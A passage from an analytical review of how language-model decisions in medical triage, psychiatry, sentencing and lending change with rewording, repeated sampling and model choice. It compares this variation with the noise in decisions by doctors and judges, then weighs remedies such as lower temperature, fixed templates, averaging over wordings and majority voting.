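| MedGemma 4B | 0.65 (17%) | 0.67 (16%) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.55 (22%) | 0.28 (36%) |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.39 (30%) | 0.23 (38%) |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.05 (48%) | 0.24 (38%) |

All the models were given the same cases and prompts, so the results are useful evidence about model size. The two large commercial models did well, and four of the five small open ones did worse. But Qwen2-VL, which has only 7 billion parameters, was as steady as GPT-5 in the first experiment, so size can't be the whole explanation.

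Two details make it hard to attribute the percentages to wording alone. The role-play prompt in the first experiment seems to have told the model to prioritize the image over the report, which changes the task as well as the wording. GPT-5 also ran at its default temperature because its interface didn't allow zero, and the researchers report no baseline from repeating identical prompts, so some of its disagreement is probably sampling variance.

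High agreement between prompts is also weak evidence that these models read X-rays consistently, because the models barely used the X-rays. Given only the report, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 83% of the time, the same as with both the report and the image. Given only the image, they were right 67% and 68% of the time. When Restrepo and colleagues replaced the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. Much of the stability in the table may come from the models reading the same report four times.

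Adding five old reports to the prompt made little difference to the two large models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. Restrepo and colleagues call these reports irrelevant, which is surely true of the wrist ultrasound, but a radiologist would want to see the earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one.

### Risk scores in psychiatry

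In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) also added facts that shouldn't matter. They generated 50 artificial patients, each with 15 clinical features, and asked four models to score each patient's risk of needing hospitalization. They then added up to 50 other facts, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Each model scored every profile five times under each of four sets of instructions, for 44,000 runs in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, some fairly recent and some older.

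The measure was the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added facts and the average score without them. Random variation between identical runs makes this measure positive on average, even if the added facts have no effect. For example, if one patient's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across identical runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/5), or about 3.2 points. The average absolute difference is then about 2.5 points.

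The baseline profile has a difference of zero because the formula compares it with itself. Panda and colleagues found that the first five added facts caused the largest jump in every model, and concluded that even a little irrelevant information destabilises a score. Part of that jump is bound to be sampling variance, and a second set of runs on the unaltered profile would have shown how much.

The test for a trend is sounder. It checks whether the difference keeps growing as more facts are added, which a constant amount of sampling variance can't cause. After correction for multiple tests, the trend was significant in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and instructions: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama, one for Claude and none for Gemini. The abstract, however, describes an effect across all models and prompts.

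The models were not clearly wrong to respond to some of the "insignificant" facts, such as exercise, religion and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might well ask about. It is harder to defend adding 0.5 to a patient's risk for having a driving licence or subtracting 0.2 for donating blood, as models did in their explanations. Panda and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect what moved the score.

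The four sets of instructions were not equivalent rewordings either. One called for formal causal logic with contributions that add up exactly, and another called for a focus on personal consequences. The "logical" instructions changed the size of the instability in all four models. This gives developers a good reason to settle on a set of instructions before testing anything else, but it doesn't measure how much results vary when equivalent instructions are worded differently. The paper mostly gives p-values, so readers can't tell whether any patient's score would have changed enough to affect an admission decision.

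### Treatment choices without a right answer

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of frontier models. The researchers used a language model to write 50 dilemmas, which doctors then selected and edited. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options. In one, a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain can stay on a ventilator or receive comfort care, and the parents want treatment to continue. When 25 US physicians answered all 50, there were 24 dilemmas in which neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Because the dilemmas have no reference answers, the researchers could measure how much a model's decisions varied but not whether they were correct.

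For the paraphrase test, the researchers identified the phrases in each case that carried an ethical value, such as a patient's stated wish. They reworded one phrase at a time, changing from 20% to 100% of its words across five levels, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each version ten times at temperature 1. To compare paraphrasing with a change that should affect the decision, the researchers also reversed the phrase's meaning, so that a patient who wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B.

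| Version of the case | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 3% |
| Paraphrased, at each of the five levels | Below 9% |
| Ethical content reversed | 23% |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that the low variability of these models isn't an artefact of phrasing. The contrast with the reversed versions supports this conclusion, as does the finding that the amount of rewording explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the flip rate.

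The study also describes the paraphrase results as statistically indistinguishable from the retest baseline (p = 0.58), which is less convincing because the test compares ranks. If most cases never flip under any wording, a rank test can easily miss a large effect in a few of them. The average flip rates, up to 9% for paraphrases against 3% for retests, are consistent with such an effect.

The 3% is probably a little too low, because the researchers used the same ten runs to find the model's usual decision and to count departures from it. Suppose a model decided a case by coin toss. Ten runs might split 6 to 4 or 7 to 3, and departures from the majority would average 34% (leaving out ties, as the researchers did). A fresh set of runs would depart from that majority 50% of the time. The distortion is tiny for clear cases, but part of the gap between 3% and 9% may come from this method of calculation.

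Even when the researchers reversed a value-laden phrase, the models changed their decision only 23% of the time. That may be reasonable if other facts in the case settle the matter. But a model that gives little weight to the patient's wishes will also rarely change its decision when those wishes are reworded. Testers should therefore include reversed cases, because a low flip rate is reassuring only if the model responds when the facts change.

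The rewording also left most of the text unchanged, so the versions differed less than two people's messages would. The test is good evidence that frontier models tolerate local paraphrasing in a carefully written case, but it doesn't cover a patient who tells the whole story in a different style.

Changing the model can matter more than rewording the prompt. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the original 50 cases on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 92% of the cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2, but its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 cases. A test of repeatability alone would have shown the improvement but missed the changed recommendations.

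### Patients who write differently

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied the effect of writing styles shared by groups of patients. They took 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 messages that GPT-4 had written as fictional cancer patients, and altered the text in nine ways. "Uncertain" language (words like "maybe" and "I think") represented patients with health anxiety, and "colorful" language (exclamations like "oh god") represented patients with a dramatic manner. Typos and stray spaces represented people who have limited English or are less comfortable with technology.

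GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version in free text three times at temperature 0.7. All four are much less capable than the models of 2026. A small Llama model then labeled each reply by whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. The researchers checked these labels by hand.

The table shows results for advice to manage at home. Every figure is the excess over the matching retest baseline, in percentage points.

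| Change to the message | Any change in the advice | Change to self-management | Change to self-management when the patient needed more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The paper's headline figure of about 7–9% covers changes in either direction, as does the first column of numbers. Changes towards self-management rose by about 5 points on average, and wrong changes in that direction rose by about 4.

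Auditors who pool all patients could easily dismiss an effect of this size. In an invented group of patients who all need to see a doctor, nine in ten write plainly and one in ten writes dramatically. The assistant wrongly tells 4% of the plain writers and 10% of the dramatic writers to stay at home. The overall error rate is 4.6%, so the total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.046 × 0.954 = 0.0439. The variance between the two styles is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.06² = 0.0003, less than 1% of the total.

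A patient who always writes dramatically faces two and a half times the usual risk, even though style looks like a trivial source of noise in the pooled data. For her, the extra 6 points are bias, as in the earlier example of patients who keep to one style.

This argument holds only if the errors lean in one direction. Gourabathina and colleagues say they set out to show that responses change, not that a given edit will reliably push them one way. In their data, however, all nine edits increased the changes towards self-management, eight of them significantly. Overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same, which suggests that mistakes in the other direction became rarer. A general shift towards recommending less care would produce this pattern, sparing some patients a needless appointment and keeping others from one they needed.

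Some of the edits arguably change the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. "I'm not sure" is new information if it casts doubt on a symptom, and a doctor might respond to it too. This objection doesn't apply to capital letters or stray spaces, which carry no medical information.

After the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Under most of the edits, advice on whether to see a clinician changed more often for women, and more often wrongly told them to stay away. Advice on self-management changed more often for men, even without any edit, but the models were more likely to tell women to look after themselves when they needed care.

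The gap is worrying, but the comparison is rough. The women and men in the data had different illnesses, which may explain some of the difference. Clinicians' reference answers were available for 80% of one set and 60% of the other, or roughly 137 patients. If half of those patients were women, 7 points is about five patients.

Swapping the gender in the same message is a cleaner test. The swap changed self-management advice by 7.8 points more than resampling did, but typos changed it by 7.0 points more, so most of the swap's effect may have nothing to do with gender. Yang and colleagues found the same when they compared gender swaps with ordinary paraphrases. Swaps and typos differed more in the direction of the change. The swap moved 5.2% of recommendations towards self-management, compared with 1.0% for typos. Because the swap turned women into men as well as men into women, this difference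 doesn't show which gender fared worse.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The advice still differed between patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. So deleting "female" from a record may not remove a gender gap in the advice, although the guesses could be partly based on the illness, which also affects the advice.

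Li and colleagues studied the effect of removing style. They had several models, which they describe as frontier models, list possible diagnoses from patients' original messages and from the neutral rewrites described earlier. The neutral versions produced shorter lists with a higher share of plausible diagnoses, closer to the lists doctors write. But those lists also omitted more of the likely diagnoses and more of the dangerous ones.

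This happened consistently across models, so it is a systematic shift rather than random variation. Which version is better depends on who reads the list. A doctor may prefer the shorter one, while someone in Dana's position would not want it to omit the blood clot. The comparison has two limitations. The neutral versions also left out content, such as the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. Language models also compiled the reference lists, and they may share blind spots with the models under test.

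In a smaller pilot, Li and colleagues altered the tone of exam questions and asked GPT-4.1-mini to name the diagnosis without giving it any options. Adding an urgent, anxious sentence or retelling the case in the first person changed whether some answers were right. Both changes had less effect than removing symptoms or changing the answer format.

### Where the evidence is thin

The studies differ so much in design that a comparison of their headline numbers can mislead. Three features matter most:

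| Study | Source of the cases | Required reply | Retest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Exam questions | One letter | Not needed |
| Alkaeed | Exam questions | An option with an explanation | None |
| Restrepo and colleagues | Hospital X-rays and reports | Yes or no | None |
| Panda and colleagues | Generated profiles | Risk score | None |
| Chandak and colleagues | Generated dilemmas, edited by doctors | One of two options | Yes |
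| Gourabathina and colleagues | Reddit posts and generated messages | Free text | Yes |

A missing retest baseline makes the effect of wording look larger than it is, but the other two weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. Exam questions are complete and tidy, so a model can probably answer them more consistently than a message typed on a phone. But exam writers also include distractors and close alternatives, which reduce the right answer's margin over the others and make the model more likely to change its answer.

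The answer formats used in these studies limit how well their findings apply to Dana. Only Gourabathina and colleagues tested rewording with both free-text advice and a retest baseline, and the models they tested are old. Chandak and colleagues let models answer freely in their main experiment but required a structured choice in the paraphrase test. The dispute over ChatGPT Health showed that a result from one format may not hold in another.

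The evidence that frontier models are steadier is limited. The figures of 7–17% for small models and less than 9% for large ones come from tests that also differed in the cases and the amount of rewording. The X-ray study avoids that problem, but it used only four prompts and a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in these studies, was tested on repeated prompts but not on reworded ones. It is reasonable to expect a current frontier model to be steadier than an 8-billion-parameter one, but not to assume any particular flip rate for it.

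A deployed assistant can also ask questions, which might in principle make up for differences in the opening message, but the one relevant study found no sign of this. Gourabathina and colleagues altered 1,333 exam-style cases and had the models diagnose them in several ways, including a conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in the conversations and 7.5 points when the models read the case. In every setting, however, putting the text in lower case lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the patient's gender. These edits are so different that the similar losses suggest something else about the altered runs may have contributed.

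None of these studies followed what patients did with the advice. In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, participants chose what to tell the assistant, so the facts varied along with the wording. A trial could separate the two by randomly assigning each person's message to be left alone or reworded, with a check that the rewording kept the facts the same. Researchers could then compare what the two groups decided to do.

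## How models compare with doctors, judges and other professionals

The professionals a model would assist also disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so a flip rate of 9% may not be as poor as it looks. When one model reads the same text repeatedly, its decisions usually vary less than those of a group of professionals reading that text. It is unclear whether rewording changes a model's decisions more than a professional's. The studies that gave models and professionals the same altered texts either didn't separate the effect of the alterations from differences between people, or were too small to detect a modest effect.

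### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, people and models need to judge the same cases, because disagreement depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. They also need to see the same rewordings, answer in the same format, and judge each wording more than once.

Testing people on two wordings of the same case is harder than testing a model, because they may remember the first wording. Researchers can wait some weeks before showing a doctor the second version, or show each doctor only one. Different doctors sometimes disagree even about identical text, so researchers who use the second method should measure how often two doctors disagree about the same wording and use that as the baseline.

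| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter who decides? | Several professionals read the same text | Several models read the same text |
| Is one adviser consistent? | One professional sees the case again weeks later | One model gets the identical prompt again |
| Does wording matter? | Randomly chosen halves of a group read different wordings | One model reads every wording |

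Rerunning a model is equivalent to having one doctor decide the same case twice. A common mistake is to compare reruns with the variation across a whole profession and conclude that the model is more consistent than a doctor. For a patient, though, the comparison with a whole profession can be the right one. A patient who rings a GP practice gets whichever doctor is on duty, so differences between doctors are part of the patient's risk. If the practice used one assistant for everybody, the patient would face that assistant's wording variance and sampling variance instead.

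### How much professionals vary

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of doctors' decisions. The most useful one here is a survey by Rutkow and colleagues, in which surgeons judged 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The surgeons also disagreed with one another. More than 90% gave the same answer in only 5 cases, and fewer than 70% did in 8 cases. However, more than 95% agreed in 8 of 9 control cases, so the level of agreement depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

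The review gives these results in bands, so the figures here use the middle of each band. Surgeons reversed about 23% of their own answers. Assuming each answer was simply for or against an operation, two surgeons disagreed about 32% of the time. On these rough figures, a surgeon answering twice would disagree with their own first answer about 70% as often as two surgeons disagree with each other. *Noise* tentatively ranks stable differences between judges above occasion noise, the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. The surgeons' results don't fit that ranking, though some surgeons may have had good reasons to change their minds.

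The review is less useful as a guide to the kinds of noise. None of the 14 studies discussed noise as such, so the reviewers assigned the labels afterwards. They also equated level noise with disagreement between doctors, but that disagreement includes pattern noise too. Some studies compared different patients, so differences between the patients could explain part of the variation.

The evidence on judges is clearer. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 20 real case files, with identifying details altered, to 50 US federal judges. For one defendant, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. At least six judges gave him 15 years or more and at least six gave him 5 years or less, so a few eccentric judges don't explain the range. Parole would have narrowed the gap, since he would have become eligible after between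 1 year and 6 years 8 months, depending on the sentence. But in 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

Very few of the judges were consistently severe or lenient, so most of the scatter was pattern noise. Comparing judges' averages would miss much of it. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith) estimates an expected difference of about 17%, or 4.9 months, between two typical judges' average sentences in real cases from 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect.

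Each judge in the 1974 study sentenced each defendant only once. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) used a similar design with 264 federal judges and 16 hypothetical cases, and warned that not repeating cases probably understates disparity. It doesn't seem to understate total disparity, because a single round of answers already contains occasion noise, but the design can't separate that noise from stable pattern noise.

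Partridge and Eldridge also wrote two versions of each of ten other cases, changing one feature, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. They gave each version to a random half of the judges. The same design would work for rewordings that keep the meaning the same.

These sentencing figures are too old to describe today's courts, but sentences still differed between judges after the guidelines were introduced. The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded in 2012 that sentences increasingly depended on which judge had the case, and it cited that conclusion in a later report (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2019).

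### Giving people and models the same altered texts

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison in medicine. Its 800 texts are based on 200 original cases. Patients' messages appeared with the gender swapped or removed, or with uncertain or colourful language. Exam-style and dermatology cases appeared as written, as a conversation between two AI agents, and as a summary of that conversation.

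Three medical students from a group of 36, whom the paper calls clinicians, read each text. They answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician, and whether the patient should get a test or other resource. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med answered the same questions three times each.

Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style but less sensitive to format. Both conclusions have problems.

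The conclusion about gender and style is based on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. It was higher for the students, so the researchers concluded that the students' decisions were steadier. But Yang and colleagues found that mutual information is unreliable when nearly all answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home, which the students did about 37 percentage points more often.

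Suppose a model says yes to 2% of cases and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits, because its answers vary so little. A group of students that says yes to 40% of cases and changes 20% of its answers, equally in both directions, has mutual information of 0.26 bits. The measure therefore ranks the students as steadier, even though only they changed any answers. The models may have been more sensitive to style, but this measure can't establish that.

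To measure the effect of format, the researchers counted changed recommendations directly, and the students' recommendations changed about 20 percentage points more often than the models'. But no student saw two versions of the same case, so every comparison was between different people. Agreement among the students was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on Fleiss' kappa. At a kappa of 0.3, with 40% of answers being yes, two students reading identical text would disagree 34% of the time, which alone could account for the gap. Three students read every version, so the missing baseline, how often students disagree about identical text, can be calculated from the dataset.

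After reading summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer tests and other resources. Disagreement between students doesn't readily explain a shift in one direction. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated conversations and summaries may have hidden or dropped clinical information. If so, the students were right to change their advice, and the models should have changed theirs too.

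A smaller study tested much newer models and came closer to rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists in Poland, where official boards decide whether a disabled person needs long-term care. The models and experts assessed fictional people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. Some cases had two versions, one with the person's difficulties at the start and the other with them spread through the text.

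The order had no significant effect on either group, but the study had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers accept that the change may have been too subtle. They also compared how often each group granted support overall, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The experts' profession made a clearer difference. On average, the models granted support in 3.57 of ten cases, physicians in 3.67 and psychologists in 5.35. A tester who had recruited only psychologists would therefore have called the models' severity a bias, but one who had recruited only physicians would have called it normal. Interviews with the experts suggest that the two professions may have differed because they read "basic life needs" differently. Most physicians took it to mean things like eating and dressing, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs.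 Most of the models used the narrower meaning.

The number of grants varied more across the models' runs (standard deviation 2.68) than among physicians (2.00) or psychologists (2.21). If each board chose its own model, severity might therefore vary as much as it does within one profession.

### Asking the same question again

Most other comparisons repeat an identical prompt, so they measure sampling variance and differences between models. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six models about four hospital patients. One patient had heart failure and a haemoglobin level just below the usual threshold for a transfusion. The researchers chose questions on which doctors are known to differ and asked each model every question five times, in fresh sessions.

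Some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs (40%), the maximum, but half of the 24 combinations of model and patient never changed. Based on the published counts, two answers from the same model differed 25% of the time, and two from different models differed 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. For these patients, the recommendation depended more on which model was used than on random variation between runs.

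The 25% is close to the rate at which the surgeons in Rutkow's study reversed themselves, but the two studies used different cases, and Landon and colleagues tested no doctors. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Chandak and colleagues' study allows a better comparison, because 25 physicians and several newer models judged the same treatment dilemmas. On nearly half of the dilemmas, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree at least 42% of the time. Repeated runs of a model departed from its usual decision 3% of the time on average. This is good evidence that repeated runs of one frontier model agree with each other more than different physicians do. It doesn't show that the model is more consistent than an individual physician, because the comparison doesn't include physicians judging the same dilemmas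 twice.

Business research has also found that models repeat their decisions far more consistently than people do. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary for managers from Nanyang Technological University, makes this claim and adds that models react more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. The underlying paper, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), supports the first claim well but not the second.

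Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Claude models play a seller who sets the lowest acceptable price in 60 rounds of an auction, and compared them with people who had played the same game. Average profits were similar, but the standard deviation of prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the models' prices correlated at more than 0.99 between runs. Another task was to order newspapers before knowing the demand, and the models' orders again varied much less than people's.

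The experiments don't test rewording, so they don't give a hospital or bank evidence that models are more sensitive to wording than people are. The closest test varies the number of bidders, which changes the facts of the scenario. GPT-4o raised its average price from 2 with one bidder to the low twenties with several. But once there were four bidders, all three models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26, while people kept raising theirs to nearly 40 with ten bidders. The models sometimes reacted more than people and sometimes less.

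A model can also make nearly the same decisions every time and still be inaccurate. *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (2025), a small hackathon project by Ng, Reese and Zeneli, had two models decide 40 US Supreme Court cases 20 times each. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave its most common decision in 100% of runs and DeepSeek's model in 98.5%, but they matched the court's decision only 48% and 45% of the time. Always ruling for the first party would have been right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. Ng and colleagues left small changes to the prompt for later work, so a different summary of the facts might still have changed the models' decisions.

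### Emotional appeals and writing style

A sad story can sway people who are supposed to apply a rule. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether it also sways models. They wrote nine cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals, each with a rule that settles the answer. In one, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a subject such as a botanical garden. The correct decision in both versions is to refuse the loan.

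Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each version 20 times. The emotional passages changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.4). Individual decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, about equally in both directions. Much of that could be sampling variance, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The result held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such passages.

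Chun and Elkins describe the effect as about a hundred times smaller than in people. They express it as Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The models had an *h* of 0.003. The human studies cited for comparison found 0.3 to 0.8, enough to move a 50% approval rate by about 15 to 36 percentage points. But the people in those studies judged different cases from the models. The closest human example is jurors told by a judge to disregard inadmissible evidence, and weighing evidence at a trial is much harder than the models' task of checking whether 672 is below 680. Loan officers given the same nine files might have done just as well as the models.

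The models did worse when the rule required judgment. To check that their decisions could change, the researchers altered a decisive fact. The models then gave the right answer at least 97% of the time in four of the loan and triage cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that depended on the quality of the documents. In those two cases, some of the models' resistance to emotion may have been a general failure to respond to changes in the prompt.

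Adding a story isn't an equivalent rewording, so the study doesn't contradict the evidence that wording changes decisions. It suggests that irrelevant text has little effect when there is a clear rule with a measurable threshold, which Dana's case lacks.

In an older Anthropic study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) looked at style across a wider range of decisions. They put 70 kinds of question to Claude 2.0, such as whether to approve a mortgage, make a job offer or grant parole. They varied the person's age, race and gender, then had a model rewrite the questions as a formal list, in emotional language, with typos and in several other styles.

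Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to people over 60. These patterns largely held in every prompt style, but emotional language made them larger and a formal list made them smaller. Someone who tested only one style would have found the direction of the patterns but might have misjudged their size. The model is long obsolete, and the study didn't compare it with human decision-makers. The study also compared average probabilities for different groups, so it doesn't show how often a particular applicant's decision would change.

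### One model in place of many judges

Using one model everywhere is attractive because outcomes could stop depending on who makes the decision. The defendant who might have received 3 years or 20, depending on the judge, would get the same sentence in every courtroom, provided that the prompt was the same and sampling variance was small.

Uniform decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a hospital chose one of its doctors at random to triage every patient. Differences between doctors would disappear, but the expected squared error would stay the same. The chosen doctor's leanings, which used to be part of the hospital's noise, would now affect every patient and count as bias. Replacing many professionals with one model reduces error only if the model makes smaller errors than the average professional.

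A shared error also removes the protection of a second opinion. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, and their mistakes are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused everywhere. If all three use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 10%. Real lenders share some prejudices, so the true difference would be smaller. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have written about this danger. Tamkin and colleagues describe it as one system's arbitrary biases turning into systematic exclusion.

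Giving professionals the same model wouldn't make their decisions uniform in practice, because they would word their prompts differently. Two loan officers could summarise the same file differently and get different answers. Their own judgment would also affect the summaries, since an officer who thinks an applicant is risky may mention the missed payment first or leave out the pay rise. Some of the variation between professionals would therefore remain.

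It is uncertain how much disagreement differences between prompts would restore. The frontier models that Chandak and colleagues tested changed fewer than 9% of decisions after local paraphrasing, while the surgeons in Rutkow's study disagreed about 32% of the time. The cases are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but careful rewording alone probably wouldn't restore all the disagreement found in a profession. Summaries that leave out different facts could restore much more.

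Differences in wording also wouldn't reliably protect people from a shared error. In the Anthropic study, the direction of the model's preferences stayed the same in every prompt style, so applicants could face the same bias everywhere, as well as random variation from the wording. Some people could also take more advantage of that variation than others. A defendant's lawyer with access to the model could try ten accurate summaries of the case and submit the one that produced the shortest sentence, while a defendant without a lawyer would probably submit the first one he wrote.

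## Reducing the variance

A hospital has several options if its assistant's advice changes when a question is reworded. The cheapest are to change a setting or a prompt template. Others require more calls to the model, and the most expensive is to retrain it. Most of these options reduce noise but leave bias unchanged, and some turn noise into bias by making inconsistent errors consistent.

### Lowering the temperature

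A lower temperature reduces only occasion noise. In the worked example with two cases and three wordings, occasion noise² accounts for 4 of the 137.33 mean squared error. Removing all of it would lower the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the scores, from 11.72 to 11.55.

A lower temperature can even increase wording variance. Dana's messages 1 and 2 get different triage levels 55% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0. Kishore similarly warns that, for ratings, a low temperature makes repeated runs agree but doesn't reduce differences between prompts.

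### One template for everyone

Giving the model the same hospital instructions every time costs nothing per call and removes the variation between instructions. But every case then relies on one version of the many the hospital could have written, and that version's error becomes a bias shared by all of them.

Suppose the three wordings in the worked example are three versions of the instructions. The mean squared error is 104 under wording 1, 54 under wording 2 and 254 under wording 3. The average is 137.33, the same as when the wordings are mixed, so picking one wording at random and using it for every patient doesn't reduce the expected error. The hospital needs reference answers to find out that wording 2 has the lowest error.

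A fixed instruction may be misleadingly worded, as some benchmark questions are. Faghih and colleagues found that misleading wordings affected 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions for the typical model.

An intake form also standardises what the patient enters. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) lists remedies for human noise from Kahneman's work, and the form resembles the mildest of them, which is to have everyone gather and combine information in the same way. A form with boxes for age, symptoms and timing can collect facts that people leave out of their opening messages. But if it has a free-text box, Dana can still type either "not breathless" or "not short of breath". If a model fills in the form from her message, her wording can affect what it enters.

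A test on chest X-rays suggests that putting questions into a template helps a little. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) converted reworded questions to the form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before giving them to MedGemma 4B. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 12.4%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. The model ran at temperature zero, so identical questions should have produced almost no flips. Some differences between versions must have survived the conversion, perhaps in the name of the finding ("collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax").

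### Averaging over several wordings

Software can reword Dana's message several times, send every version to the model and average the scores. If the noise in each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over *k* wordings is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The noise variance falls as 1/*k* when ρ is zero, but when ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of wordings removes only half of it.

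Some correlation is likely, because the software starts from only one message. If something in Dana's phrasing raises the score, the rewordings may keep it. Twenty paraphrases of one message are therefore less useful than twenty messages that different people wrote from the same facts.

The table applies this to the worked example, assuming the software draws each wording at random from a large population with the same components.

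| Change | Bias² | Noise² | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37.33 | 11.72 |
| Average three wordings, ρ = 0.5 | 100 | 24.89 | 11.18 |
| Average three wordings, ρ = 0 | 100 | 12.44 | 10.60 |
| Average ten wordings, ρ = 0 | 100 | 3.73 | 10.18 |
| Halve the bias, one wording | 25 | 37.33 | 7.90 |

Averaging over three independent wordings triples the number of calls but reduces the typical error by only a tenth. More averaging can't bring the error below 10 points, because the scores are biased upward by that amount. A hospital with good reference answers would do better to use them to correct the bias. Averaging helps more when most of the error is noise.

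Averaging over several phrasings can also give worse results than a single good prompt. *PathLang* (2026), which tests models that match descriptions to microscope slides, found that averaging reduced fragility without eliminating it. It helped models whose single prompt performed below the average of the set and hurt models when weaker phrasings diluted the best ones.

Which text the system varies also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that uses eight prompt templates with different personas and phrasings. This design averages over the instructions but leaves the clinical text unchanged, so the effect of the clinical text's own wording remains.

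### Majority voting

For triage levels, the system can take the most common answer instead of an average. With two options and independent wordings, the chance that the vote is right depends on whether most wordings already give the right answer:

| Wordings that give the right answer | Vote of three is right | Vote of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
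| 10% | 3% | 1% |

Voting therefore helps patients whose cases the model gets right on 60% of wordings and harms those whose cases it gets right on 40%. If a hospital had equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would stay at 50%.

With five votes, model X's accuracy rises from 80% to 94% because its errors are spread evenly over all patients. Model Y stays at 80% because it always gets the same patients wrong. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general result that a committee of models approaches 100% accuracy as it grows if each member is right more than half the time. This can't hold if the members make the same mistakes, which is likely when the committee is one model reading several wordings.

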